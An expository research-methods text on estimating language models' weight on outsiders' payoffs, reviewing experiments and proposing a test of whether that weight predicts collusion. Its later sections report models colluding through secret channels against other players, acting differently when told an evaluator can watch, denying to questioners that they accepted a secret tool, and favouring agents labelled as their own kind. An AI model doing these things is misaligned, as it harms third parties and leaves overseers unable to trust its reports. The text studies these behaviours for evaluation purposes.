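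Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o the three games that van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people, with six sets of payoffs for each game. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees what the first has done before choosing. In the trust game, one player can invest money that the other can return or keep. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split and the other can reject it. GPT-4o stated its choices in both roles and its beliefs about the other player, in 50 sessions of 18 separate conversations each.

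There are two sets of estimates. The second is from *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* by Chen, Hansen and Lu, which summarizes the same study and proposes using such games to certify AI systems.

| | People | GPT-4o, Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Aversion to being behind | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
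| Kantian weight | 0.10 | 0.05 | not distinguishable from zero |

Both sources found that GPT-4o was far more averse to being ahead than people were. Ignoring the small Kantian weight, the estimate of 0.61 means that GPT-4o values a point for a poorer player as much as about 1.6 points for itself, compared with 0.3 for people. The sources disagree about GPT-4o's attitude to being behind and about whether it has any Kantian concern, so the results on those two questions are weak evidence.

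The estimated weight for being ahead also has a problem, because GPT-4o cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. When the first player had cooperated in the sequential prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o did the same 98% of the time on average, compared with 31% for people. In one version, cooperating meant giving up 45 points so that the other player gained only 35. GPT-4o cooperated in 90% of cases and people in 15%. In another, it meant giving up 5 points so that the other player gained 55, and the rates were 98% and 50%. Making each point worth $5,000 instead of $0.50 didn't change the pattern.

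An agent cooperates in the first of these versions only if its aversion to being ahead exceeds 0.56 (45 divided by the gap of 80 points). No other choice in the experiment seems to require a higher aversion. Agents with aversions of 0.6 and 0.9 would therefore make almost the same choices, and the estimate depends heavily on how often GPT-4o deviated from its usual answer. GPT-4o may also just be following a rule to cooperate. Lu and colleagues caution that the parameters summarize behavior within an assumed model and don't reveal GPT-4o's true preferences.

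The result does not hold for language models in general either. Chen and colleagues write that other frontier models show similar patterns, but o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, almost never cooperated in the same games. They cooperated only by accepting offers in the ultimatum game, which pays more than rejecting them.

Lu and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 examples each, which provides another test with known weights. The first version learned from the choices of a purely selfish agent, with all three parameters at zero. Its estimated aversion to being ahead was 0.22 and its estimated Kantian weight was 0.17. The second learned from an agent with a Kantian weight of 0.5 and no inequality aversion. Its estimated Kantian weight was fairly close, at 0.41, but its estimated aversion to being ahead was 0.44 when it should have been zero. As with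 the personas, it isn't clear how much of the error comes from incomplete training and how much from the method. Lu and colleagues note that the Kantian weight is hard to identify when an agent expects others to behave as it does, because its expectations then coincide with the Kantian comparison.

All three games have only two players, so every weight concerns the other player. An experiment with simulated sellers in the same study suggests that these weights might reveal little about outsiders. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, GPT-4o set the highest prices of the three versions, close to the monopoly level. So a model that seems to value its partner's payoff more than its own may still be willing to join that partner in overcharging buyers. The sellers saw quantities and profits but not what buyers lost, so we can't calculate an ω from their prices.

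### Prompts fitted to human choices

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton use GPT-4o for a different purpose, to predict what people will do. They search for instructions that make its choices match human data, then test those instructions in other games. Some candidate instructions describe how many steps ahead a player reasons. They can also tune any numerical parameters they include in the instructions.

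The tuned agents predicted people's choices well. In four new games, they reduced the prediction error by 53–73% compared with GPT-4o without special instructions. In the 1,500 randomly drawn games, they gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices. These results describe the human participants and GPT-4o's ability to imitate them, but they don't provide an estimate of the weight GPT-4o puts on anyone when it acts for itself.

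The study has a useful warning for anyone who builds test agents with known weights. An instruction to offer between $6 and $9 at random could match human choices perfectly in a $20 dictator game but would make no sense with $5. An instruction to be self-interested but fair might match the same data and still apply in the smaller game. Similarly, a prompt that makes an agent stop colluding at a harm of 60 hasn't necessarily given it an ω of 0.3. The agent would also have to stop at 30 when the gains are half as large.

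### What each study identifies

| Study | Models | Weights estimated | Distance from an outsider weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abels and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Qwen 3.8 27B | Own payoff, partner's payoff, payoff gap, environment | Cooperation can harm the environment, but it isn't a person or agent, it has its own unit, and its weight can't be negative |
| Cook and colleagues | Nine open-weight models, with a tenth tested but not estimated | Aversion to being ahead of or behind one recipient | No outsider; the offers show whether aversion to being ahead exceeds 0.5 but not its size |
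| Lu and colleagues | GPT-4o, plus two versions trained on known weights | Aversion to being ahead of or behind one other player, Kantian weight | No outsider; near-constant cooperation gives little more than a lower limit on aversion to being ahead |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same three parameters, with different values | The same as for Lu and colleagues |
| Manning and Horton | GPT-4o with instructions fitted to human data | None for the model itself | The fitted instructions describe how people play |

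## Checking what the estimate measures and predicts

A regression returns an ω for almost any set of choices, including those of an agent that misread the payoffs or followed a rule that ignores them. A small standard error doesn't rule out either problem. A researcher therefore has to check the choices, and then test whether ω predicts what the agent does in other situations.

### Choices that contradict each other

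Economists use the generalized axiom of revealed preference to test whether any utility function could explain a set of choices. Two choices can be enough to violate it. Suppose an agent has 60 tokens to divide between itself and an outsider. In the first choice, a token is worth 1 point to the agent or 2 points to the outsider. The agent keeps 50 tokens, so it gets 50 points and the outsider gets 20. In the second choice, a token is worth 2 points to the agent or 1 point to the outsider. The agent keeps 10 tokens, so it gets 20 points and the outsider gets 50.

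At the first exchange rate, 20 points for the agent and 50 for the outsider would have cost 20 + 25 = 45 tokens. The agent could have bought that outcome with 15 tokens left over, so its choice implies that it prefers 50 points for itself and 20 for the outsider. At the second exchange rate, 50 for the agent and 20 for the outsider would also have cost 45 tokens, so its choice there implies the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with both payoffs fits both choices, so no positive ω does.

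The axiom applies the same test to longer chains of choices. If an agent chose X when it could afford Y, and Y when it could afford Z, it must not choose Z when X would have left tokens to spare. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits measured the size of violations with a consistency index, which is the largest factor by which every budget can be multiplied to make the contradictions disappear. In this example the index is 45/60, or 0.75.

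Choices between acting and declining have no budgets, but similar tests work. Suppose each member gains 10, and the agent acts 90% of the time at a harm of 25, 40% at 40 and 85% at 60. No constant ω fits, because the rate can't fall and then rise as harm grows. It must keep falling if ω is positive and keep rising if ω is negative. The weighted sum also implies that an agent willing to take each of two joint actions separately is willing to take both together. The agent in the running example accepts gains of 10 and 10 with a harm of 40, and gains of 20 and 0 with a harm of 60, so it should also accept the two combined, which give gains of 30 and 10 with a harm of 100. An agent that accepts the first two but refuses the combination may still have stable preferences, but they aren't linear.

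Some contradictions are only noise, so the researcher can simulate an agent with the estimated α, ω and λ, count its contradictions on the same questions, and reject the weighted sum if the real agent produces many more.

Buchanan and Foster tested their twelve models in this way before estimating any aversion to financial risk, checking six conditions that did not include the generalized axiom. One condition, transitivity, requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that instead prefers C to A could lose money by repeatedly paying to swap one option for another it prefers. The models scored at or near perfect on transitivity, on rejecting options that were worse in every respect, and on responding smoothly to gradual changes. They did worst on two conditions about presentation, because an option's position and the addition of a clearly worse option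 affected the strength of their preferences.

These failures changed the models' actual choices only when two options were nearly equal in value. This complicates estimating an outsider weight, because the questions near the switching point are the most informative but also the most exposed to such effects. Good results for risk also don't guarantee good results for harm to others, so a researcher should run the tests again on the choices used to estimate ω. Passing them is only a minimum requirement, because an agent that declines everything or always picks the option with the largest number in it never contradicts itself.

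### Refusals that ignore the size of the harm

An agent may avoid harming outsiders without considering how much harm it would do. Suppose it acts 97% of the time when nobody loses anything and 40% of the time at every harm level from 5 to 500. With α = 0.8, λ = 0.2 and gains of 10 each, an ω of zero and a fixed penalty of about 20 for causing any harm reproduce both rates. Reporting only that ω is zero would wrongly make the agent look indifferent to outsiders. If only its refusals were reported, it would seem to weigh the size of their losses, although its acceptance rate stays the same as those losses grow.

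People show a related insensitivity to the number of outsiders. In *One, Two, Many*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2017) had participants choose how many units of a good to provide. The good could benefit the decider, a receiver (the partner, in our terms) or both, and it cost each payer (the outsiders) money. There were 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers. In one game, the decider and the receiver each gained 1 per unit and each payer lost 1, so the harm ratio rose with the number of payers. The last column of the table shows what the weighted sum predicts for the running example.

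| Payers | Harm ratio | Change in utility per unit, with α = 0.8 and ω = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 4 | −0.6 |
| 16 | 8 | −3.0 |
| 32 | 16 | −7.8 |

This agent would provide as much as possible with 1 or 4 payers and nothing with 8 or more. On average, the participants provided less with 4 payers than with 1, but made about the same choices with 4, 8, 16 or 32. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), the researchers' summary, reports an average of 5.6 units with 32 payers. The decider and the receiver together gained 11.2 units, and the payers together lost 179.2.

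People can count the payers and still give a flat response. A purely selfish person has no reason to provide less when there are more payers, and neither does someone who cares only about whoever has least. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Us and Them* (2014), the receiver started with 5 tokens and everybody else with 15, so providing 5 units in a game like this one makes the receiver and the payers equal, however many payers there are.

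To separate these motives, Schumacher and colleagues added games in which only the decider or only the receiver benefited. About 40% of participants were not completely selfish yet ignored the number of payers when only the decider gained, and a similar share ignored it when only the receiver gained. The researchers put the share who did at least one of these at around 65%, but they also report a correlation of 0.63 between the two, which would imply more overlap and a total closer to 50%.

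Lack of information probably doesn't explain the pattern. In the 2014 version, 383 students in Munich saw the total group payoff on the screen for every decision, and had to answer two control questions correctly before taking part. Provision again fell as the number of payers rose from one to three, then stayed level up to forty. Decisions were less likely to take effect in larger groups, which might have made people careless, but giving did not depend on group size in games that cost the payers nothing. Schumacher and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that the weight people place on the payers rises with their number but levels off.

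If a language model's concern for outsiders grew little as their number rose, an ω estimated with one outsider would be badly wrong for many. Suppose the weight on n outsiders is 0.3 × 2n/(n + 1), which is 0.3 for one outsider and never exceeds 0.6. When each member gains 10, the agent accepts a harm of up to 60 to a single outsider. With 32 outsiders, it accepts a harm of about 31 to each, or 990 in total. A researcher who tested only the large group and added up the losses would calculate an ω of 0.018. Researchers can address this by repeating some choices with 1, 4 and 32 outsiders of equal wealth and, if the results differ, reporting ω for each number.

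### Misread payoffs

An agent can also be insensitive to numbers because it misreads them. If ten outsiders lose 10 points each, the agent in the running example should act about 8% of the time. If it misreads the total loss as 10 rather than 100, it acts 95% of the time. An agent that makes this mistake in 30% of conversations therefore acts in about 34% of them, and looks much less concerned about outsiders than it is.

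A direct check is to ask the agent what each party would end up with under both options. Asking before the choice could change it by drawing attention to the outsider, so it is safer to ask afterwards or in separate conversations that use the same prompt. If errors are common, the researcher should rewrite the prompt, for example by stating the loss per outsider and the total, and collect the choices again. Discarding the conversations with errors can introduce bias, because an agent may misread some kinds of choices more often than others. Correct answers don't prove that the agent used the numbers when it chose, so the researcher still has to check that acceptance rates change with the numbers.

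### Wording and the order of the options

An order effect is easiest to judge in points of harm. Suppose listing the joint action first raises the log odds of acting by 0.6. In the running example, each point of harm lowers the log odds by 0.06, so this order raises the switching point by 10 points, from 60 to 70. A researcher who always listed the action first would calculate an ω of 0.26, and one who always listed it second would calculate 0.36 if that order had the opposite effect. Randomizing the order and adding the order variable described earlier largely removes this bias.

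Wording is harder to deal with because the alternatives can't all be listed. Zeng and Rudzicz, who found that their models' acceptance of secret tools depended on the word "unfair", also tried subtler changes. Qwen2.5-7B always accepted the private channel when the prompt attributed it to the game's designer, but never when the prompt left the designer out. When the prompt raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted most offers no more than 16% of the time. The one exception was an acceptance rate of 52% when the prompt also warned of penalties. Three of the four smallest models still accepted between 55% and 100% of offers when the prompt raised ethical concerns without mentioning penalties.

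Answers often jumped between 0% and 100% from one wording to another but hardly varied within a wording. The researcher should therefore repeat the whole grid under ten or more wordings and report the spread of the estimates. If ω is 0.3 in the median wording but ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, the switching point for gains of 10 each ranges from 120 to 30. A standard error of 0.02 from one wording would then make the estimate look more precise than it is.

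An agent can reasonably respond to some changes in wording, though, because they carry information. The word "unfair" indicates that somebody considers the action wrong, and a tool from the game's designer might count as part of the rules. Changing the players' names or calling the points "credits" shouldn't matter, so any spread across such versions is unwanted. It is best to use plain, neutral wording for the main estimate and to report the effect of moral language separately.

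### Recognizing a test, and points that nobody receives

An agent that suspects it is being tested may spare outsiders because it expects the examiner to approve. To study this, Zeng and Rudzicz told four newer models either that an outside evaluator could inspect their decision about a secret tool or that the evaluator could not. The table shows the offer for which each model's acceptance changed most. Each figure is based on 50 answers.

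| Model and offer | No evaluator mentioned | Evaluator can inspect | Evaluator cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hint described as unfair | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, hint described as unfair | 28% | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, neutrally worded channel | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, channel described as unfair | 100% | 20% | 64% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result looks like a response to being watched. Claude Sonnet 5 refused when the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that could not see the decision. A researcher who compared only the first two columns would have mistaken this for a response to being watched. Both OpenAI models accepted every neutrally worded offer in all three conditions, so the cue doesn't always matter. To check an outsider weight in the same way, a researcher can estimate ω with each of the three statements and see whether it changes.

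A researcher should measure an agent's behavior from logs and treat the agent's account of it as separate evidence, because agents sometimes deny what they did. In a follow-up, the experimenters asked models that had accepted a neutrally worded secret tool whether they had accepted it. The models denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the questioner supposedly had no access to the record. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time in that condition.

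The estimate may also depend on whether the points are worth real money. In Schumacher and colleagues' 2014 experiment, one randomly chosen decision determined what everyone in a group was paid, at half a euro per token. When a language model takes 60 points from an outsider, usually nobody loses anything, and a model with that information may answer as if it were solving a puzzle. The researcher can make the outsider's payoff real by telling the model that a charity will receive a donation that shrinks with each point of harm, and then making that donation. If ω is much higher with real money, the estimate from imaginary points is a poor predictor of behavior toward real victims.

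Giving the agent a real stake is harder. The closest available substitute is probably computing time that it needs to finish a task, since losing that time at least interferes with something the agent is trying to do.

### Predicting choices at new payoffs

An estimate that passes these checks should predict choices the researcher left out of the fitting. In the running example, suppose the agent gains 30 and its partner gains 10. The predicted switching point is (30 + 8)/0.3, or about 127. At a choice precision of 0.2, the agent should act about 83% of the time at a harm of 100, 60% at 120 and 20% at 150. If the standard errors are 0.08 for α and 0.02 for ω, and the errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for the switching point runs from about 109 to 144.

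These payoffs also test whether the agent's utility function is a weighted sum. When each member gains 10, the rule-following agent with a fixed penalty of 6 and an ω of 0.2 has the same switching point as the running example. When the gains are 30 and 10, it switches at 160, and the agent whose penalty is 2.32 times the square root of the harm switches at about 268. The weighted sum predicts 127, so an observed switching point of 155 would count against it, even though 155 is much closer to 127 than to the total-welfare maximizer's 40.

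The researcher should write down the predictions before collecting the answers, and compare their accuracy with that of a simple alternative, such as predicting that the agent will stop at the same level of harm as before, whatever the gains. If the alternative is equally accurate, the weights have not improved the predictions. If the weights do better, that shows only that they predict answers to similar questions. An estimate used to draw conclusions about collusion also has to predict behavior in settings where agents can actually collude.

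### Measuring collusion by who gains and who loses

For that purpose the researcher needs a definition of collusion that doesn't depend on what agents say or intend. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, formally define collusion for games in which players see only part of the situation and events are partly random. Zeng and Rudzicz take two versions of the definition from that paper. Under the weaker version, a change from the players' baseline behavior is collusive if it raises the expected payoffs of at least two players and lowers the expected payoff of at least one other, the victim. The stronger version also requires that no player could gain by changing strategy alone, both in the baseline and after the change. Zeng and Rudzicz use the weaker version because language models may not play so rationally.

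The weaker version requires s, p and h to be positive. Under this definition, an agent that loses 10 so that its partner can gain 30 isn't colluding, even though the group gains. The definition also doesn't depend on the size of the harm, so even an agent that maximizes total welfare can meet it, as in the opening case. A researcher testing an outsider weight must therefore measure the size of the gains and losses, not just classify the outcome as collusion.

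The two games in the secret-tools experiment show how much this matters. Each had four players, run by small language models (7 or 8 billion parameters). In Liar's Bar, players put down cards and may bluff about them, and the next player can challenge. Once two players had the private channel, they rarely challenged and often promised not to challenge each other. Their average score per game rose from 10.3 to 31.8. The other two players averaged 3.1, compared with 3.9 in games without the tool.

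In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a river, and they can briefly freeze one another. After the private channel opened, the victims' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3. The colluders' average went from 6.8 to 5.9, a change that was not statistically significant. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the colluders still gained, because their cumulative score ended above the baseline.

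We can treat these changes as G and h. In Liar's Bar, the victims lost about 4 points for every 100 the colluders gained, because a player whose cards go unchallenged can collect bonus points that nobody else loses. A total-welfare maximizer would have colluded too, so colluding there is almost no evidence of a low ω. In Cleanup, the victims lost a great deal and the colluders gained little or nothing, so it is a much better game for distinguishing the weights. However, the players could not have known these totals in advance, so a researcher would need to tell them the likely effects or let them learn from earlier rounds.

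### Coalition advantage in cooperative work

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion among agents that are supposed to pursue a common objective, the sum of their individual rewards. The agents transfer patients between hospitals, allocate software tasks or schedule meetings. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and they discuss their plans before acting.

An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside. If two coalition members could have earned 1 and 3 more, and two outsiders 6 and 10 more, the advantage is 8 − 2 = 6. A positive advantage means that members came closer, on average, than outsiders to the most they could have earned.

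In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a secret channel and compared the results with runs that had only a public one, using nineteen models. Without any instruction to collude, the coalition's advantage rose in 11 models (58%). When the prompt told the pair to maximize their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 (79%). Another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the rating rose by at least one point in 2 models without the instruction and in 15 with it.

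The uninstructed result is weaker than it looks, because any increase counts, however small. If the channel had no effect and increases and decreases were equally likely, 11 or more of the 19 models would show an increase about a third of the time. 15 or more would do so only about 1% of the time, so the effect of the instruction is much harder to attribute to chance.

What agents wrote was also a poor guide to what they did. Across models, the correlation between the change in advantage and the change in the rating was −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. Some agents planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't help them. Checking an outsider weight only against what agents write would therefore test it against the wrong outcome.

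Coalition advantage is also an imperfect measure. It can rise because two agents with an extra channel coordinate better, without harming anyone else, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of the added communication. It also depends on what the coalition can do. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed for lack of options. A low advantage in such a case is weak evidence about ω. Because each agent has its own reward, a researcher can avoid part of the problem by calculating G and h directly, as the differences in reward between runs with and without the secret channel.

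### Behavior in realistic settings

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how language models treat other models in seven more realistic settings. They define welfare regard as considering, for another being's own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm it. They measured behavior that looks like welfare regard in five models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In one setting, an agent has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and another agent can't make progress unless the first gives up some of its places. In another, the agent manages an agent that receives hostile comments on its work.

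Averaged over all settings, Claude showed such behavior 38% of the time and the other models between 27% and 32%. The rates differed widely between settings. Grok had the second-lowest average but was the most willing to give up its places in the queue. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subordinate 43% of the time, but a struggling colleague only 14%. Comforting somebody requires little sacrifice, so these behaviors don't all measure the same trade-off. Even so, the results suggest that a ranking of models by ω in one setting may not hold in another.

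Claude, at least, weighed the downside of stepping in as a utility function predicts. In a variant where it reviewed conversations between agents, it could step in when one agent abused another, but was told that this would leave between 0 and 200 other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when the number was below 3, and did so less often as the number rose. This is the closest the study comes to a payoff grid, but the results cover only the three conversations, out of six, in which the number made a difference. Stepping in also affected other conversations and not Claude's own payoff, so the point at which it stopped stepping in would show how it weighs some outsiders against others, as in choices where the agent has no stake.

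Claude also shared more often with agents labeled as Claude. In a procurement task, it gave resources to a GPT-5.5 agent labeled as Claude Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, and to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent labeled as GPT-5.5 in 15%. When the researchers varied the label and the underlying model separately, only the label had a significant effect. Claude rarely mentioned the label in its explanations. It usually cited efficiency when it shared with an agent labeled as Claude, and the need to focus on its own task when it withheld resources from an agent labeled as another model.

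An estimate of ω from choices about "player C" may not apply to an outsider the agent believes is a copy of itself, a competitor's model or a person. The researcher should estimate ω separately for each kind of outsider that matters, changing only the label.

Cassel and colleagues say they have no strong evidence about why the models acted as they did. A model may help because it is generally helpful, or avoid anything that resembles harm, without considering the recipient's welfare. Models explicitly mentioned being in a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts, but the researchers still expect that suspicion of a test influenced some behavior.

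### A study to test whether the weight predicts collusion

Neither Colosseum nor the welfare study estimated an outsider weight beforehand, so they can't show whether such a weight would have predicted their results. A study that could test this might go as follows.

1. Estimate α and ω for each model from the 30-choice grid in at least ten neutral wordings, and publish the predictions before running anything else.
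2. Build several tasks whose logs record what every agent earns, such as a simulated market with buyers, a hospital allocation and a shared computing queue. In each, a scripted partner offers the model a joint action that costs outsiders something, so that the model doesn't have to guess what its partner will do.
3. Vary the cost to outsiders so that harm ratios run from 0.5 to 10, and tell the model how large the gains and losses are. Run each task without the offer too, so that the differences in earnings give the actual G and h.
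4. Find the harm ratio at which each model stops accepting, and compare it with the prediction. For α = 0.8, ω = 0.3 and equal gains, that is a ratio of 3.
5. Check whether the predictions beat simpler ones based on a model's refusal rate, its general ability, or the assumption that all models have the same ω.

The number of models limits what such a study can show. With ten models, the correlation between predicted and observed stopping points must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and a correlation of 0.63 would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.90. If the true correlation were 0.5, ten models would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. The threshold falls to 0.44 with twenty models and 0.31 with forty.

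Measurement error makes a correlation even harder to detect. If the true correlation is 0.8 but 30% of the variation in each measure is noise, the expected correlation is 0.56, which a study of ten models would often miss. Research on people suggests that even 0.56 may be optimistic. In Böhm and colleagues' football experiment, the weights, age and gender together explained 12% of the variation in behavior, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Detecting a correlation that small would take more than 30 models, and several versions from one developer aren't fully independent.

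Comparing each model with its own predictions uses the data better. If a model's switching point is predicted to fall from a harm of 67 to 53 when the gain moves from the agent to its partner, the researcher can test that prediction in every task, so ten models supply many comparisons. Changing ω deliberately would be an even stronger test. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have chosen levels of aversion to financial risk, and its later choices matched the targets closely. If researchers could train versions of a model with outsider weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, the version with the highest weight should be the first to stop colluding as the harm rises. If all three behaved alike in the market task, the weight would describe only how they answer the questionnaire.

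### How far to trust the estimates

There is good reason to think these estimates can capture something real. AI models' choices about risk were orderly enough for a utility function to describe them, and Claude's willingness to step in fell as the cost rose. Abels and colleagues' fitted models predicted some behavior in games they had not been fitted to. An estimated weight also gives predictions that later data can contradict, such as a switching point of 127.

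The first objection to these estimates is that they may not be stable. A change of wording can turn universal acceptance into universal refusal, a label can more than triple the rate of sharing, and the same models had different partner weights in choice tasks and games. The ranking of models can also change, which is a problem even if the absolute value of ω matters less than whether one model's value is higher than another's. Under neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel more often than Qwen2.5-72B but accepted the strategic hint less often. In an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli warns that any measurement of this kind may undermine the analysis built on it if it leaves out or badly defines an important property. A single ω is badly defined if models follow rules about harm instead of trading it off.

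How much to trust the estimate depends on its use. If ω hardly changes across neutral wordings and predicts held-out choices, it is probably a good summary of how the model treats that kind of outsider in short written choices with similar stakes. Deciding whether a model is safe to deploy alongside others would also require evidence from tasks like those in the proposed study. For that decision, a high estimate deserves more suspicion than a low one, because a model that recognizes a test usually has more reason to appear considerate than callous.
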